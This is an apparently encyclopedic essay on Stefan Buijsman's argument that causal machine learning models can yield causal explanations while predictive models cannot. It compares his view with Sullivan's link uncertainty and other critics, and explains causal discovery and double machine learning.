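# Stefan Buijsman on causal explanation and scientific understanding from machine learning models

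## Can a model that nobody fully understands help us understand the world?

Machine learning models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable parameters to data, instead of from rules a programmer writes. Scientists use them to predict how proteins fold and to replace computationally intensive parts of climate simulations, and also use them in astronomy and materials science. Most are predictive models, trained only to predict an outcome accurately from inputs. Usually nobody can say how such a model arrives at a given prediction. Since science is supposed to explain things as well as forecast them, philosophers have asked whether such a model can help anyone explain or understand the phenomenon it predicts.

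Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at TU Delft, argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* (2023) that models built for causal inference can yield causal explanations of phenomena, while ordinary predictive models yield at best candidate explanations that scientists still have to test. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that weak evidence connecting a model to the world limits our understanding much more than our ignorance of the model's inner workings does. Buijsman offers his view as an alternative to hers, though his question is about explanation rather than understanding.

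### How a deep network works, and why it is opaque

Most of the debate concerns deep neural networks. Such a network consists of simple units in layers: an input layer that holds the data as numbers, a series of hidden layers, and an output layer that delivers the prediction. Every connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, usually adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ:

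$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The value *a* is then an input to the next layer. A large network repeats this step across hundreds of millions of connections or more.

Engineers choose the number of layers, the function σ and the form of the input data, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random. In supervised learning, the training examples come with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with what they show. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the engineers test the network on examples kept out of the training data. If it does well, they expect it to do well on similar new cases.

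After training, the engineers know every weight but still cannot say what the network is doing with its inputs. Buijsman says this is because the network has millions of parameters and nothing inside it represents anything recognizable. A physical model might have a variable for temperature, whereas a unit deep in a network responds to a complicated combination of input features that nobody can interpret. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, add that training automatically adjusts too many weights for anyone to monitor directly.

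A model is usually called opaque when its users do not know the steps or features by which it reaches its outputs. The term goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on what they can claim to know. So a network that is opaque today could become less so later.

### Understanding a model and understanding with one

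People can sometimes use a tool they don't understand to learn about something else. A driver can see from the fuel gauge that the tank is half empty without knowing how the gauge works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws on John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, and the vehicle, which is the representation we use to understand it. With a street map of Manhattan, the map is the vehicle and Manhattan is the object. Sullivan asks whether a neural network can be a good vehicle even for people who understand little about the network.

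What counts as success depends on the kind of understanding sought. Explanatory understanding means grasping an explanation of why something is the case, such as why a patient developed diabetes or why a metal bar rusted. Objectual understanding means grasping the connections within a whole subject matter, such as the presidency or politics (Jonathan Kvanvig's examples, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*). These connections need not be explanatory. Buijsman and Durán give the example of biological classification, which can improve someone's understanding of species without explaining anything. Sullivan doesn't commit to a theory of understanding, but she starts from the view that explanation aims at it ("explaining why helps us to understand why"), so she mostly has explanatory understanding in mind.

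A how-possibly explanation describes how a phenomenon could come about, without evidence that it does come about that way. A how-actually explanation describes how it actually comes about. For example, a detective who works out that the thief could have used the skylight has a how-possibly explanation. Footprints on the roof would help turn it into a how-actually explanation.

Buijsman needs something more exact, which he takes from James Woodward's account of causal explanation. Its basic notion is the intervention, a change to a supposed cause *C* that can affect *E* only through *C*. A randomised experiment is the standard example. *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or the probabilities of its values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation of why *E* has the value it has requires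 a true causal generalisation *E* = *f*(*C*) and the actual value of *C*, which together entail the value of *E*. The generalisation must also show how *E* would have differed if *C* had been different, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

We can explain why a spring pulls back with a force of 10 newtons by citing the fact that someone has stretched it by 5 centimetres and Hooke's law, which states that the force is proportional to the extension. By the same law, the force would have been 20 newtons at 10 centimetres. The law does not hold for every extension, since a spring breaks if stretched too far, but Woodward requires only that a generalisation hold under some range of interventions. Requiring an explanation to show how the outcome could have been different also rules out irrelevant facts. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control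 pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Buijsman reduces this to two ingredients, the actual values and a generalisation that covers the counterfactual cases. An accurate forecast can lack the generalisation, because a quantity may predict *E* very well even though changing it would not change *E*.

### What can stay hidden

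Philosophers of science have commonly held that simple, idealised models provide more understanding than complicated ones, because they are easier to work with, seem to answer more what-if questions, and highlight the factors that make a difference. If that is right, scientists who use deep networks appear to trade understanding for accuracy. Sullivan argues that they don't have to, starting with a case far simpler than a neural network.

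A computer can calculate the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040) recursively or iteratively. The recursive procedure rewrites 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on, and starts multiplying only when it can break the problem down no further. The iterative procedure updates a running product at every step. Both give the same answer, so if a climate model uses factorials, a scientist can use the model to explain a weather pattern without knowing which procedure the computer runs. Sullivan calls hidden detail of this kind an implementation black box. The detail does matter when the question is about the program itself. For example, an engineer who wants to inspect the state of the calculation halfway through has a reason to prefer the iterative version, and needs to know which one is running.

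Her next case is a model of a real social phenomenon. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Two types of actor occupy a grid with some empty squares; Schelling first used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. The process repeats until nobody moves. The board ends up segregated, even though every actor would have accepted being in a fairly small minority.

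The hidden detail is again harmless. It makes no difference whether the model runs on a board or on a computer, in whatever programming language, and nobody needs to follow the path of any particular coin. Each run goes differently and the modeller cannot foresee the final pattern, but the rule and the overall outcome stay the same.

In 1971, the model offered only a how-possibly explanation. If the coins represent people of different races and the empty squares represent vacant homes, it shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. It did not yet explain why any actual city was segregated, because there was no evidence that such preferences drive actual moves. W. A. V. Clark's empirical studies of 1991 and 1992 provided limited evidence that preferences are among the real causes. Sullivan argues that only then could the model begin to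 explain real segregation. If the evidence had shown that all segregation came from institutional racism or personal prejudice, the model would have explained none of it, however well people understood its workings.

Between 1971 and the 1990s, researchers gathered evidence linking Schelling's model to real segregation, but learned nothing important about the model's inner workings. The evidence reduced what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which she defines as "a lack of scientific and empirical evidence" supporting the link between a model and its target phenomenon. How much evidence is needed, and what kind, depends on the model and the standards of the field. Sullivan also argues that the model is still needed once the evidence is in. Surveys can show that people have certain preferences, but the model shows why a population with those preferences is likely to end up segregated.

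Sullivan makes one exception. When only a model's inputs and outputs are visible, she accepts that the prospects for understanding are poor unless background knowledge fills the gap. If all anyone knew of Schelling's model was that boards with scattered dots go in and boards with clustered dots come out, it is hard to see how it could explain segregation, or anything else. But someone who already knows what a factorial is can use a sealed factorial machine without loss. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two critics, she says that users must know an algorithm's goal, meaning the task it performs, but often don't need to know how it performs that task.

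Much therefore depends on whether deep networks fall under the exception. Sullivan says they do not. Their makers know the architecture, the training procedure and the statistical reasons for expecting a well-tested model to generalise. They also have indirect checks such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Such a check can show, for example, that a network for telling dogs from wolves is relying on snow in the background, and engineers can then reject it. Sullivan grants that these methods are approximate and leave much unexplained, but she thinks they reveal enough of a network's high-level workings for understanding to be possible.

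### Three networks, equally opaque

To separate opacity from link uncertainty, Sullivan compares three networks she considers equally opaque. The networks date from 2016 to 2018, but her argument does not depend on how well they performed.

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the electronic health records of over 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, without diagnoses as prediction targets. The network compressed each patient's record into a numerical summary, and the researchers tested how well these summaries predicted 78 diseases in 76,214 patients. According to a 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, predictions improved by up to 15% over other methods. Joel Dudley, one of the model's makers, said of such models, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

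Sullivan credits Deep Patient with how-possibly explanations. For instance, it shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past medical records alone, and nobody has to inspect the weights to learn this. It does not explain why a particular patient fell ill, or why a certain marker goes with a certain disease. Sullivan thinks this is due to gaps in medical knowledge rather than the network's opacity. Medicine does not know why many of these diseases develop in some people and not in others, so there is little to connect the network's patterns to causes. Some of the patterns also seem to track something other than causes. The network predicted diabetes without complications poorly, though this should have been easy. Its makers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes at so many routine check-ups that the frequency of tests no longer distinguished future patients. This suggests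 that the network was partly detecting doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for disease. Deep Patient's patterns would supply hypotheses for clinical trials, long-term studies of patients or further statistical models, which could reduce the uncertainty.

In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues published a melanoma classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into cancerous and harmless, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. It is no less opaque than Deep Patient. But dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they rely largely on appearance when deciding whether to take a biopsy. The network uses the same kind of information. Sullivan concludes that it can help doctors understand, and explain to patients, why a particular mole calls for a biopsy. It may also reveal new visual patterns for researchers to investigate.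 Its training images showed mostly white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan thinks this limits which patients the understanding applies to, but does not eliminate that understanding.

The extreme case is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built in 2018 to classify people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of one gay and one straight person, it told them apart in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation stems from exposure to hormones in the womb, which would also leave traces in the face. Sullivan objects that the link is almost entirely missing. Wang and Kosinski themselves say that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones or the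 shape of a face. The sample consisted of white Americans who were open about their orientation, and the design treated orientation as fixed and binary. Other studies provide evidence against the hormone theory, or against a connection between faces and orientation. Despite its striking accuracy, the network therefore doesn't help us understand why people differ in sexual orientation. Sullivan adds that the same opaque network could have helped explain this if the other scientific evidence had supported the link.

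Her argument is a controlled comparison. All three networks are equally opaque, but the understanding they provide differs, so something other than opacity must explain the difference. The evidence linking each model to its phenomenon varies in step with the understanding. The argument depends mostly on the melanoma classifier. The other two networks show that poor evidence is enough to block understanding, which hardly anyone would deny. Only the melanoma case is meant to show an opaque network providing understanding of something real, and critics have disputed whether that understanding is explanatory.

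Other writers nonetheless commonly echo Sullivan's view of link uncertainty, according to Jensen (2025), who questions it in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. In her reply to critics, Sullivan says that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations and point to causal hypotheses that further research has to justify. She has since given opacity a larger role, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists need both stronger external validation of a model and more transparency about its inner workings when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

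## Why does Buijsman think that evidence linking model to world is not enough?

Buijsman spends only a few sentences on Sullivan (2022). He notes that the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have criticised her approach extensively, agrees with them, and leaves that debate aside to give "a different positive answer". He does not go through her three networks. His one direct objection is that low link uncertainty does not by itself give scientists new causal explanations. The word "new" matters because some of the models he rejects do play a part in explanations that scientists already had. Buijsman and Durán go into more detail in their 2024 handbook chapter. Sullivan does not appear to have replied to Buijsman in print, though she has answered other critics on related points.

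### A network is not a factorial program

Räz and Beisbart, in a 2022 response to Sullivan, divide her view into a positive and a negative thesis. The positive thesis is that a model must be suitably linked to a phenomenon for us to understand the phenomenon with it. The negative thesis is that we don't need to understand how machine learning models work any better than we currently do. They attack only the negative thesis, and point out that Sullivan's three networks don't support it. Comparing the networks may show that the link matters, but all three are equally opaque, so the comparison can't show whether knowing more about the model would also help.

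The negative thesis therefore rests on cases like the factorial program. A scientist can ignore how that program works because she knows what it computes. One short rule gives the right answer for every number. Räz and Beisbart contrast this with a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images. A perfect classifier would give the right digit for every image that shows one, but nobody can write down a rule for it. People know its answers only for labelled images, of which the standard dataset has 70,000. The trained network computes a different function, which approximates the perfect one but is far too complicated for anyone to know the way they know factorials. Researchers sometimes can't even predict how the output will change when they alter an image slightly.

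Schelling's model of segregation differs from a network in the same way. Schelling himself chose the rule for when agents move, and it is simple enough to reason with. Buijsman and Durán stress that the explanation of segregation depends on our knowing this rule. Clark knew that the model was about preferences, so he could look for evidence that people really have them. Someone who wants to reduce the link uncertainty of a network has no such rule to check. Dermatologists know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but they can't infer from this which aspects of its appearance the melanoma classifier relies on. Buijsman and Durán complain that Sullivan doesn't discuss how anyone would identify the correlations a network uses, or what to do if they are too complex to follow.

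Sullivan answers that indirect checks such as saliency maps reveal enough, but Räz and Beisbart think they reveal very little. A saliency map measures how much the output would change if each pixel of one image changed slightly. It therefore describes the network's behaviour only near that image, and the map for a very similar image may look quite different. Working out how the network behaves in general could take a huge number of maps. Some widely used methods are also unreliable. They failed a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' weights or training data, which should have changed the maps. A map can still expose a fault, as with the wolf detector that relied on snow, but a sensible-looking map doesn't show that the network is sound.

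### Right answers for the wrong reasons

According to Räz and Beisbart, whether the negative thesis is true depends on how much we demand of understanding. Scientists can use networks to predict accurately, to see how something might come about, and to find ideas worth following up. These uses help, but they don't explain why a phenomenon occurs. Räz and Beisbart even doubt Sullivan's example of a how-possibly explanation, an objection that Buijsman and Durán also cite. Deep Patient may show how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, but not how schizophrenia could arise.

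Räz and Beisbart say that explanatory understanding requires knowing why a model succeeds, and that we mostly don't know this for deep networks. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of standard image collections, which left nothing general to learn. The networks still learned to reproduce the labels, which they could only do by memorising them. Yet the same kind of network does well on new images if it trains on the correct labels. Existing theory could not explain why networks memorise in one case and generalise in the other, and in 2022 Räz and Beisbart judged the question still open despite much progress.

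If nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be relying on the wrong features, as a well-known hospital model did when it rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Räz and Beisbart suggest that if theorists could prove a limit on a network's worst-case errors, the network would probably not be relying on spurious correlations.

This seems too hopeful, because such proofs usually assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a network predicts disease from how often doctors order tests, as Deep Patient partly seemed to. It could keep predicting accurately for every future patient as long as doctors kept their habits, even though ordering tests doesn't cause the disease. Buijsman's standard handles this case better, because it depends on what would happen if someone intervened to change how many tests doctors order.

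A defender of Sullivan could say that all of this is just link uncertainty, since whether a feature is the right one depends on the world. Räz and Beisbart reply that which features a network uses, and how it combines them, are facts about the network. People who learn these facts understand the model better and can better judge its link to the world, so understanding the model matters if the link does.

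Sullivan comes close to granting this in her reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. They had argued that some details of a model are as irrelevant as the colour of the ink on a map, while others, like the map's topology, are more than mere implementation. Sullivan answers that whether a detail is relevant depends on what one is trying to understand. Someone studying New York's subway needs a map that shows the right connections, but how a program calculated them makes no difference. To someone studying how software behaves in use, even the programming language can matter. She allows that people trying to understand a real phenomenon may need to know something about which features a model relies on in order to reduce link uncertainty. She hasn't worked out how much, and says she never set out to. But she thinks that in actual cases they generally know enough already, so the remaining problem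 is external. They can check the model against other models and independent evidence about the phenomenon.

Tamir and Shech had also proposed that machine learning models help us understand relationships in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect causal explanations from them as well. Sullivan replies that a model can "induce" an explanation without itself being the explanation, and that scientists then have to support the induced explanation with evidence from elsewhere.

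This is a reasonable picture of how scientists work, but accepting it means giving up much of the negative thesis, since scientists may have to look inside the model to learn what evidence they need. External checks may also be weaker than Sullivan hopes. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when models learn from complex observational data, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the data about equally well. Neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is then enough to show that anyone has found the real mechanism. Several models trained on the same data could agree and all be misleading about what causes what.

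Räz and Beisbart do allow networks the more modest role of adding to our objectual understanding of a subject by finding correlations. They find the negative thesis much more plausible if Sullivan means only this kind of understanding. Beisbart has since added, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, that whether networks give us understanding also depends on how people use them.

### PkANN and the distribution of matter

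Buijsman takes his own test case from cosmology, where Meskhidze's *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (2021) had defended a view similar to Sullivan's. Cosmologists want to know the values of certain parameters, such as the density of matter, that shaped how matter gathered into galaxies and clusters. They usually can't get these values directly from observations, so they simulate how gravity pulls matter together under many combinations of values and look for the combinations that match what they observe. A single simulation can involve over 16 million particles, and the comparison requires far more simulations than is practical to run.

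So researchers run a limited number of simulations and train a model on the results to fill in the rest. One such model, the Cosmic Emulator, needed only 37 simulations to cover five parameters and reproduced test cases to within 1%. PkANN, a neural network that does the same job, covers a wider range of values but needed about ten times as many simulations for training. Buijsman puts its deviation from the simulations at less than 1%.

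Meskhidze denies that PkANN is a black box in any troubling sense, because cosmologists already know the relevant physics and have chosen to ignore it for convenience. She uses a distinction from the philosopher Robert Batterman to say what they can explain with PkANN. A type (i) why-question asks why something happened in a particular case, such as why our universe has the distribution of matter that it has. A type (ii) why-question asks why things of that kind happen across many circumstances, such as why matter forms structures under so many different parameter values. Cosmologists can answer both with the simulations, and their answer to the type (ii) question is that gravity makes small differences in density grow. Meskhidze concedes that they can't answer type (ii) questions with PkANN, because it includes no laws of gravity. But they can use it to find the parameter values that led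 to the actual distribution of matter, and for type (i) questions she considers such models "just as explanatory" as the simulations.

Buijsman disagrees even about type (i) questions. PkANN helps cosmologists find the actual values, but he argues that Woodward's other ingredient, the generalisation, comes from the physical laws in the simulations. So the physics-based model explains the distribution of matter, and PkANN is a more convenient way to calculate. With only PkANN, cosmologists could not explain the distribution. He adds that nobody knows what function PkANN approximates and that, like other predictive models, it doesn't account for confounders (variables that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome).

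The complaint about confounders seems misplaced here. The researchers chose the parameter values for the training simulations, so no hidden variable could have influenced both the parameters and the results. PkANN also answers a kind of what-if question, since anyone can enter different values and see roughly what the simulation would have produced. Buijsman has a stronger case about where our confidence in those answers comes from. We believe they hold for the universe only because we trust the physics in the simulations, and with that physics we could already explain the distribution once we had the values.

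Meskhidze might accept much of this. She never claims that PkANN could explain anything without the simulations behind it, and she says one might rightly worry about a network that answers causal questions when there is no such simulation to appeal to. She and Buijsman disagree mostly about whether a tool that supplies the missing values for an existing explanation deserves credit for explaining.

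### Warming and clouds

Climate science provides a case closer to Sullivan's own proposal. In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) argue that scientists can understand a phenomenon with a machine learning model if the model fits their background knowledge well enough for them to argue that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and if they can simplify the model enough to grasp it.

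Knüsel and Baumberger's example, as Buijsman and Durán describe it, is whether humans caused the warming of the past century. Climate scientists can answer this with an energy-balance model, a single differential equation. The calculated temperature rises as the real one did if they include human influences, and stays stable if they leave them out. A machine learning model shows the same contrast with similar accuracy. Knüsel and Baumberger conclude that scientists can also use this model to explain the warming, though it does worse than the equation on everything except accuracy.

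Buijsman and Durán object that this shows only that human actions are relevant to the temperature, not why they raise it. But by the standard Buijsman takes from Woodward, naming a cause and showing what would have happened without it is already an explanation, though a shallow one. More damagingly, they doubt that anyone could have reduced the link uncertainty enough without a transparent physical model to compare the network with. If scientists need the physical model for that, they already have the explanation, and the network adds no new one.

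Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, describes what can happen when a network is used outside the conditions its physical model covered. Global climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so modellers usually represent their effects with simplified formulas. In 2018 Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine replaced such a formula with a nine-layer network trained on a year of output from a model that simulates large storm clouds explicitly. The new climate model ran stably for several simulated years and coped with sea-surface temperatures raised by up to 3°C. At 4°C, beyond anything in the training data, the belt of rain near the equator became indistinct and unrealistic patterns developed in the atmosphere.

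Kawamleh lists three other studies, from 2018 to 2020, in which machine learning models failed to generalise. She thinks they fail because they don't represent physical processes. They learn which outputs went with which inputs in the training data, but miss the physical relations that produced those outputs. Buijsman, citing her, adds that the climate network violates conservation of energy, especially outside its training range, and that Kawamleh expects the same of all similar models.

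Four studies are weak support for such a broad claim, and modellers can also combine machine learning with physics. Slashdot's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* describes a newer model by Tapio Schneider at Caltech, who uses machine learning to tune cloud parameters within traditional physics equations. The failure at 4°C doesn't by itself rule out explanation at lower temperatures, since Hooke's law also fails for a spring stretched too far. Violating conservation of energy is more serious because real clouds can't do that, so the relation the network has learned can't be quite the one that holds in the atmosphere. The case is awkward for Sullivan because the link seemed good by the usual standards. The training data came from a detailed physical model, and the network did well in its first tests.

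### Is the link missing, or the mechanism?

Sara Pernille Jensen thinks Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models. Jensen questions this analogy in a 2026 *Synthese* article. People know the mechanism in a toy model such as Schelling's because someone invented it, but they don't know whether anything in the world works that way. A network that learns from real data is connected to the world from the start, but nobody knows the causal mechanism behind the patterns it has found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. Kepler's laws, for example, described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them.

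Jensen and Buijsman both hold that a model can fit the world very well and still lack the causal information that an explanation needs, and Jensen also says that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. But Jensen asks for more than Buijsman does. If a reliable trial shows how much a drug lowers blood pressure, this is enough by Buijsman's standard to explain why a patient's blood pressure fell, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Jensen would still see uncertainty about the mechanism. Buijsman's more basic worry is whether the supposed cause affects the outcome at all. Ordering tests, for example, is correlated with disease but does not affect it. Anyone who knew the mechanism behind such a correlation would also know whether one thing affects the other, so meeting Jensen's demand would also settle Buijsman's question.

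Jensen's view may be closer to Sullivan's than the new term suggests. Sullivan said that Deep Patient fails to explain individual illnesses because of gaps in medical knowledge, and those gaps are largely in our knowledge of mechanisms.

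## Which machine learning models can yield causal explanations, according to Buijsman?

Buijsman's positive argument has two premises. The first, which he takes from Woodward, is that explaining a phenomenon means giving its causes and showing what would have happened had they been different. The second is that some machine learning models help scientists discover causal relations of this kind. He concludes that scientists can get explanations from some machine learning models. He doesn't defend the causal account of explanation, and claims only that his conclusion holds if something like it is correct. He therefore spends most of the argument defending the second premise.

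Buijsman has in mind causal models, which researchers design for a step of causal inference instead of training them only to predict. He follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing causal inference into two steps. Researchers first determine which variables influence which, then measure how strong each influence is. Buijsman argues that machine learning can do both.

### Drawing causes as arrows

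A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and no path loops back. Suppose doctors want to know the treatment effect of a drug on a patient's symptoms, meaning how much the symptoms change when someone changes the dose. Three kinds of variable can complicate this:

- Severity is a confounder, because sicker patients get higher doses and also have worse symptoms.
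- A mediator is a variable through which the cause produces its effect. If the drug works by reducing inflammation, inflammation is a mediator.
- A collider is a variable that both the cause and the outcome influence. Side effects and lingering symptoms both bring patients back to the clinic, so a return visit is a collider.

To find the drug's whole effect, doctors should compare patients of equal severity, without holding inflammation or return visits fixed. Comparing only patients with the same inflammation would hide the effect the drug has by changing inflammation. Looking only at patients who came back would make the drug seem better than it is, because those with mild symptoms mostly came back for side effects and so tended to have had high doses. The correlations alone don't show which role each variable plays, so the graph has to come first. As Buijsman stresses, the same data give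 different effects under different graphs.

### Getting arrows out of correlations

Researchers can sometimes learn part of the graph from data. In one family of methods, they draw a line between every pair of variables, then remove the line between any two that are independent, or that become independent once the value of some other variable is known. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together, but if the correlation disappears among days with the same weather, researchers remove the line between them.

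Some of the remaining lines can then be given a direction. Suppose a lawn gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are each correlated with the wet lawn but not with each other, and only arrows from both to the wet lawn produce this pattern. Now suppose muddy shoes are linked to the wet lawn but not directly to rain. That arrow must run from the lawn to the shoes, because if it ran the other way, rain and muddy shoes would be independent, as rain and the sprinkler are.

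Machine learning can carry out the independence tests. Sen, Suresh and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Powered Conditional Independence Test*, turn each test into a classification task. Suppose researchers have 3,000 days of data and want to test whether ice cream and drownings are independent given temperature. They would set aside 1,000 real days and label them 1. From the other 2,000 they would make 1,000 artificial days, labelled 0, by matching days with almost the same temperature and giving one day the other's number of drownings. The swap preserves the link each variable has with temperature but breaks any further link between ice cream and drownings. The researchers then train a classifier to separate real days from artificial ones. If it does no better than chance on days not used in training, ice cream and drownings are probably independent given temperature. If it does well, they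 have some link that temperature does not explain.

These tests have limits that better classifiers can't remove. Buijsman cites a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) that no test of conditional independence is valid for every possible distribution of the data. Even perfect tests often leave lines without a direction. If *A* influences *C* only through *B*, the independencies are the same as if *C* influenced *A* through *B* or *B* caused both.

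With only two variables, independence tests cannot show which one causes the other, because correlation is symmetrical and there is no third variable to help distinguish the two directions. Buijsman concludes that someone has to change one variable and observe the other. This is slightly too strong. In *Structural Agnostic Modeling*, Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues (2018) generated 1,000 points from the rule *Y* = 4(*X*² − 0.5)² plus noise. Each *X* gives roughly one *Y*, but a single *Y* can correspond to four different values of *X*, so a model that predicts *X* from *Y* has to be more complicated. With enough hidden units, their networks fitted the true direction better. But inferring the direction this way assumes that the true direction is the simpler one. If the relation is linear and the variables and noise are normally distributed, both directions are equally simple, so this method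 cannot identify the true one either.

### Scoring whole graphs

Another family of methods searches for the graph that best fits the data as a whole. Buijsman describes one by Lachapelle and colleagues, who train small networks to predict each variable from all the others. If the weights along every path from an input variable to the predicted variable multiply to zero, the network isn't using that input, so the graph has no arrow from it to the predicted variable.

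The method of Kalainathan and colleagues also gives each variable its own network, which generates values of that variable from the others. Switches control which of the others it can use. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated values from real ones. Training favours generated values that the discriminator can't tell from real ones, and penalises every open switch and, in the second half of the run, every loop. The switches still open after training represent the arrows in the graph. Buijsman describes this as a contest among many networks, each representing a different graph, but with the switches, the researchers don't have to try graphs one by one, which would take far too long with many variables.

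Methods like these can return a graph with every arrow in place, even when the data don't justify it. Buijsman reports that in 100 runs on the same data, the method of Kalainathan and colleagues found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times. It found some true arrows in 92 runs and others in only 4, while one false arrow appeared in 95. Researchers can't avoid such errors by repeating the search and keeping the arrows that recur, because the false arrow recurred more reliably than the true ones.

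It was nevertheless one of the better methods of its time. On simulated data with 20 variables, Kalainathan and colleagues report an average precision of 0.56, where 1 is perfect, against 0.45 for the best competitor. On simulated gene networks with 100 variables, it again came first, but with only 0.35. In their one test on real data, which used 7,466 observations of a well-studied protein network, the method beat its rivals and recovered a known chain of three proteins, raf, mek and erk.

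A result on one protein network is weak evidence of how well such methods work on real data in general, where their assumptions are often doubtful. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones and that causation never runs in a circle, but gene regulation is full of feedback loops. In a simulated challenge that included such loops, an algorithm that doesn't rule them out did best on four of five networks. McCormick's more recent warning about incompatible mechanisms also applies to any method that picks a graph by its fit.

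### Measuring the effect

Once researchers have a graph, they can estimate the strength of its arrows. Buijsman relies here on double machine learning, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. In its simple linear form, the method starts from two equations:

$$y = \theta T + g(X) + E_1$$

$$T = m(X) + E_2$$

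Here *T* is the supposed cause, *y* the outcome and *X* the confounders. θ is the treatment effect, the functions *g* and *m* describe how the confounders influence *y* and *T*, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ stand for everything else.

Let *T* be the dose of a drug, *X* the severity of the illness and *y* a symptom score, each measured from its average. Suppose each unit of the drug lowers the score by one, so θ = −1, and that *g*(*X*) = 3*X* and *m*(*X*) = 2*X*. Let *X*, *E*₁ and *E*₂ be independent, and let *X* and *E*₂ have variance 1. Then the variance of *T* is 2² + 1 = 5, and its covariance with *X* is 2.

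An analyst who ignores severity and regresses *y* on *T* gets the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *T*:

$$\frac{-5 + 3 \times 2}{5} = +0.2$$

The drug works, but it appears to make patients slightly worse, because the sickest patients take the most of it.

A more careful analyst first trains a model to estimate *g*(*X*) and subtracts the estimate from *y*. Machine learning methods usually pull their estimates towards zero or towards simpler functions, to avoid fitting noise. Suppose this one returns 2.4*X* instead of 3*X*. An influence of 0.6*X* stays behind in the outcome, and the regression gives

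$$-1 + \frac{0.6 \times 2}{5} = -0.76$$

Double machine learning predicts both *T* and *y* from *X* alone, then regresses what is left of *y* on what is left of *T*. The best prediction of *T* is 2*X*, which leaves *E*₂. The best prediction of *y* is −2*X* + 3*X* = *X*, which leaves −*E*₂ + *E*₁. The regression gives a coefficient of −1, which is the true effect of *T* on *y*.

Buijsman says that ordinary predictive models get the effect wrong because they neglect the influence of *X* on *T*. This is only half of Chernozhukov and colleagues' explanation, in which the bias requires both a dose that depends on *X* and a shrunken estimate of *g*. An analyst who knew that *g*(*X*) was exactly 3*X* could subtract it and get the correct effect, −1, without looking at how severity affects the dose.

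Double machine learning also uses shrunken estimates, but their errors multiply. If both predictions in the example are a fifth too small, it gives −0.79, hardly better than the careful analyst's −0.76. If both are a tenth too small, it gives −0.94, whereas the careful analyst, subtracting a *g* that is a tenth too small, gets −0.88. Halving the shrinkage halves the careful analyst's error but cuts the error of double machine learning to little more than a quarter. With enough data, the bias of double machine learning therefore falls much faster.

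Analysts also fit the two predictive models on one part of the data and compare the remainders on another. Buijsman says this prevents overfitting in case *E*₁ and *E*₂ are correlated. In the paper he cites, *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017), the reason is that a flexible model can overfit by partly memorising the noise in its training cases, which distorts the remainders for those cases.

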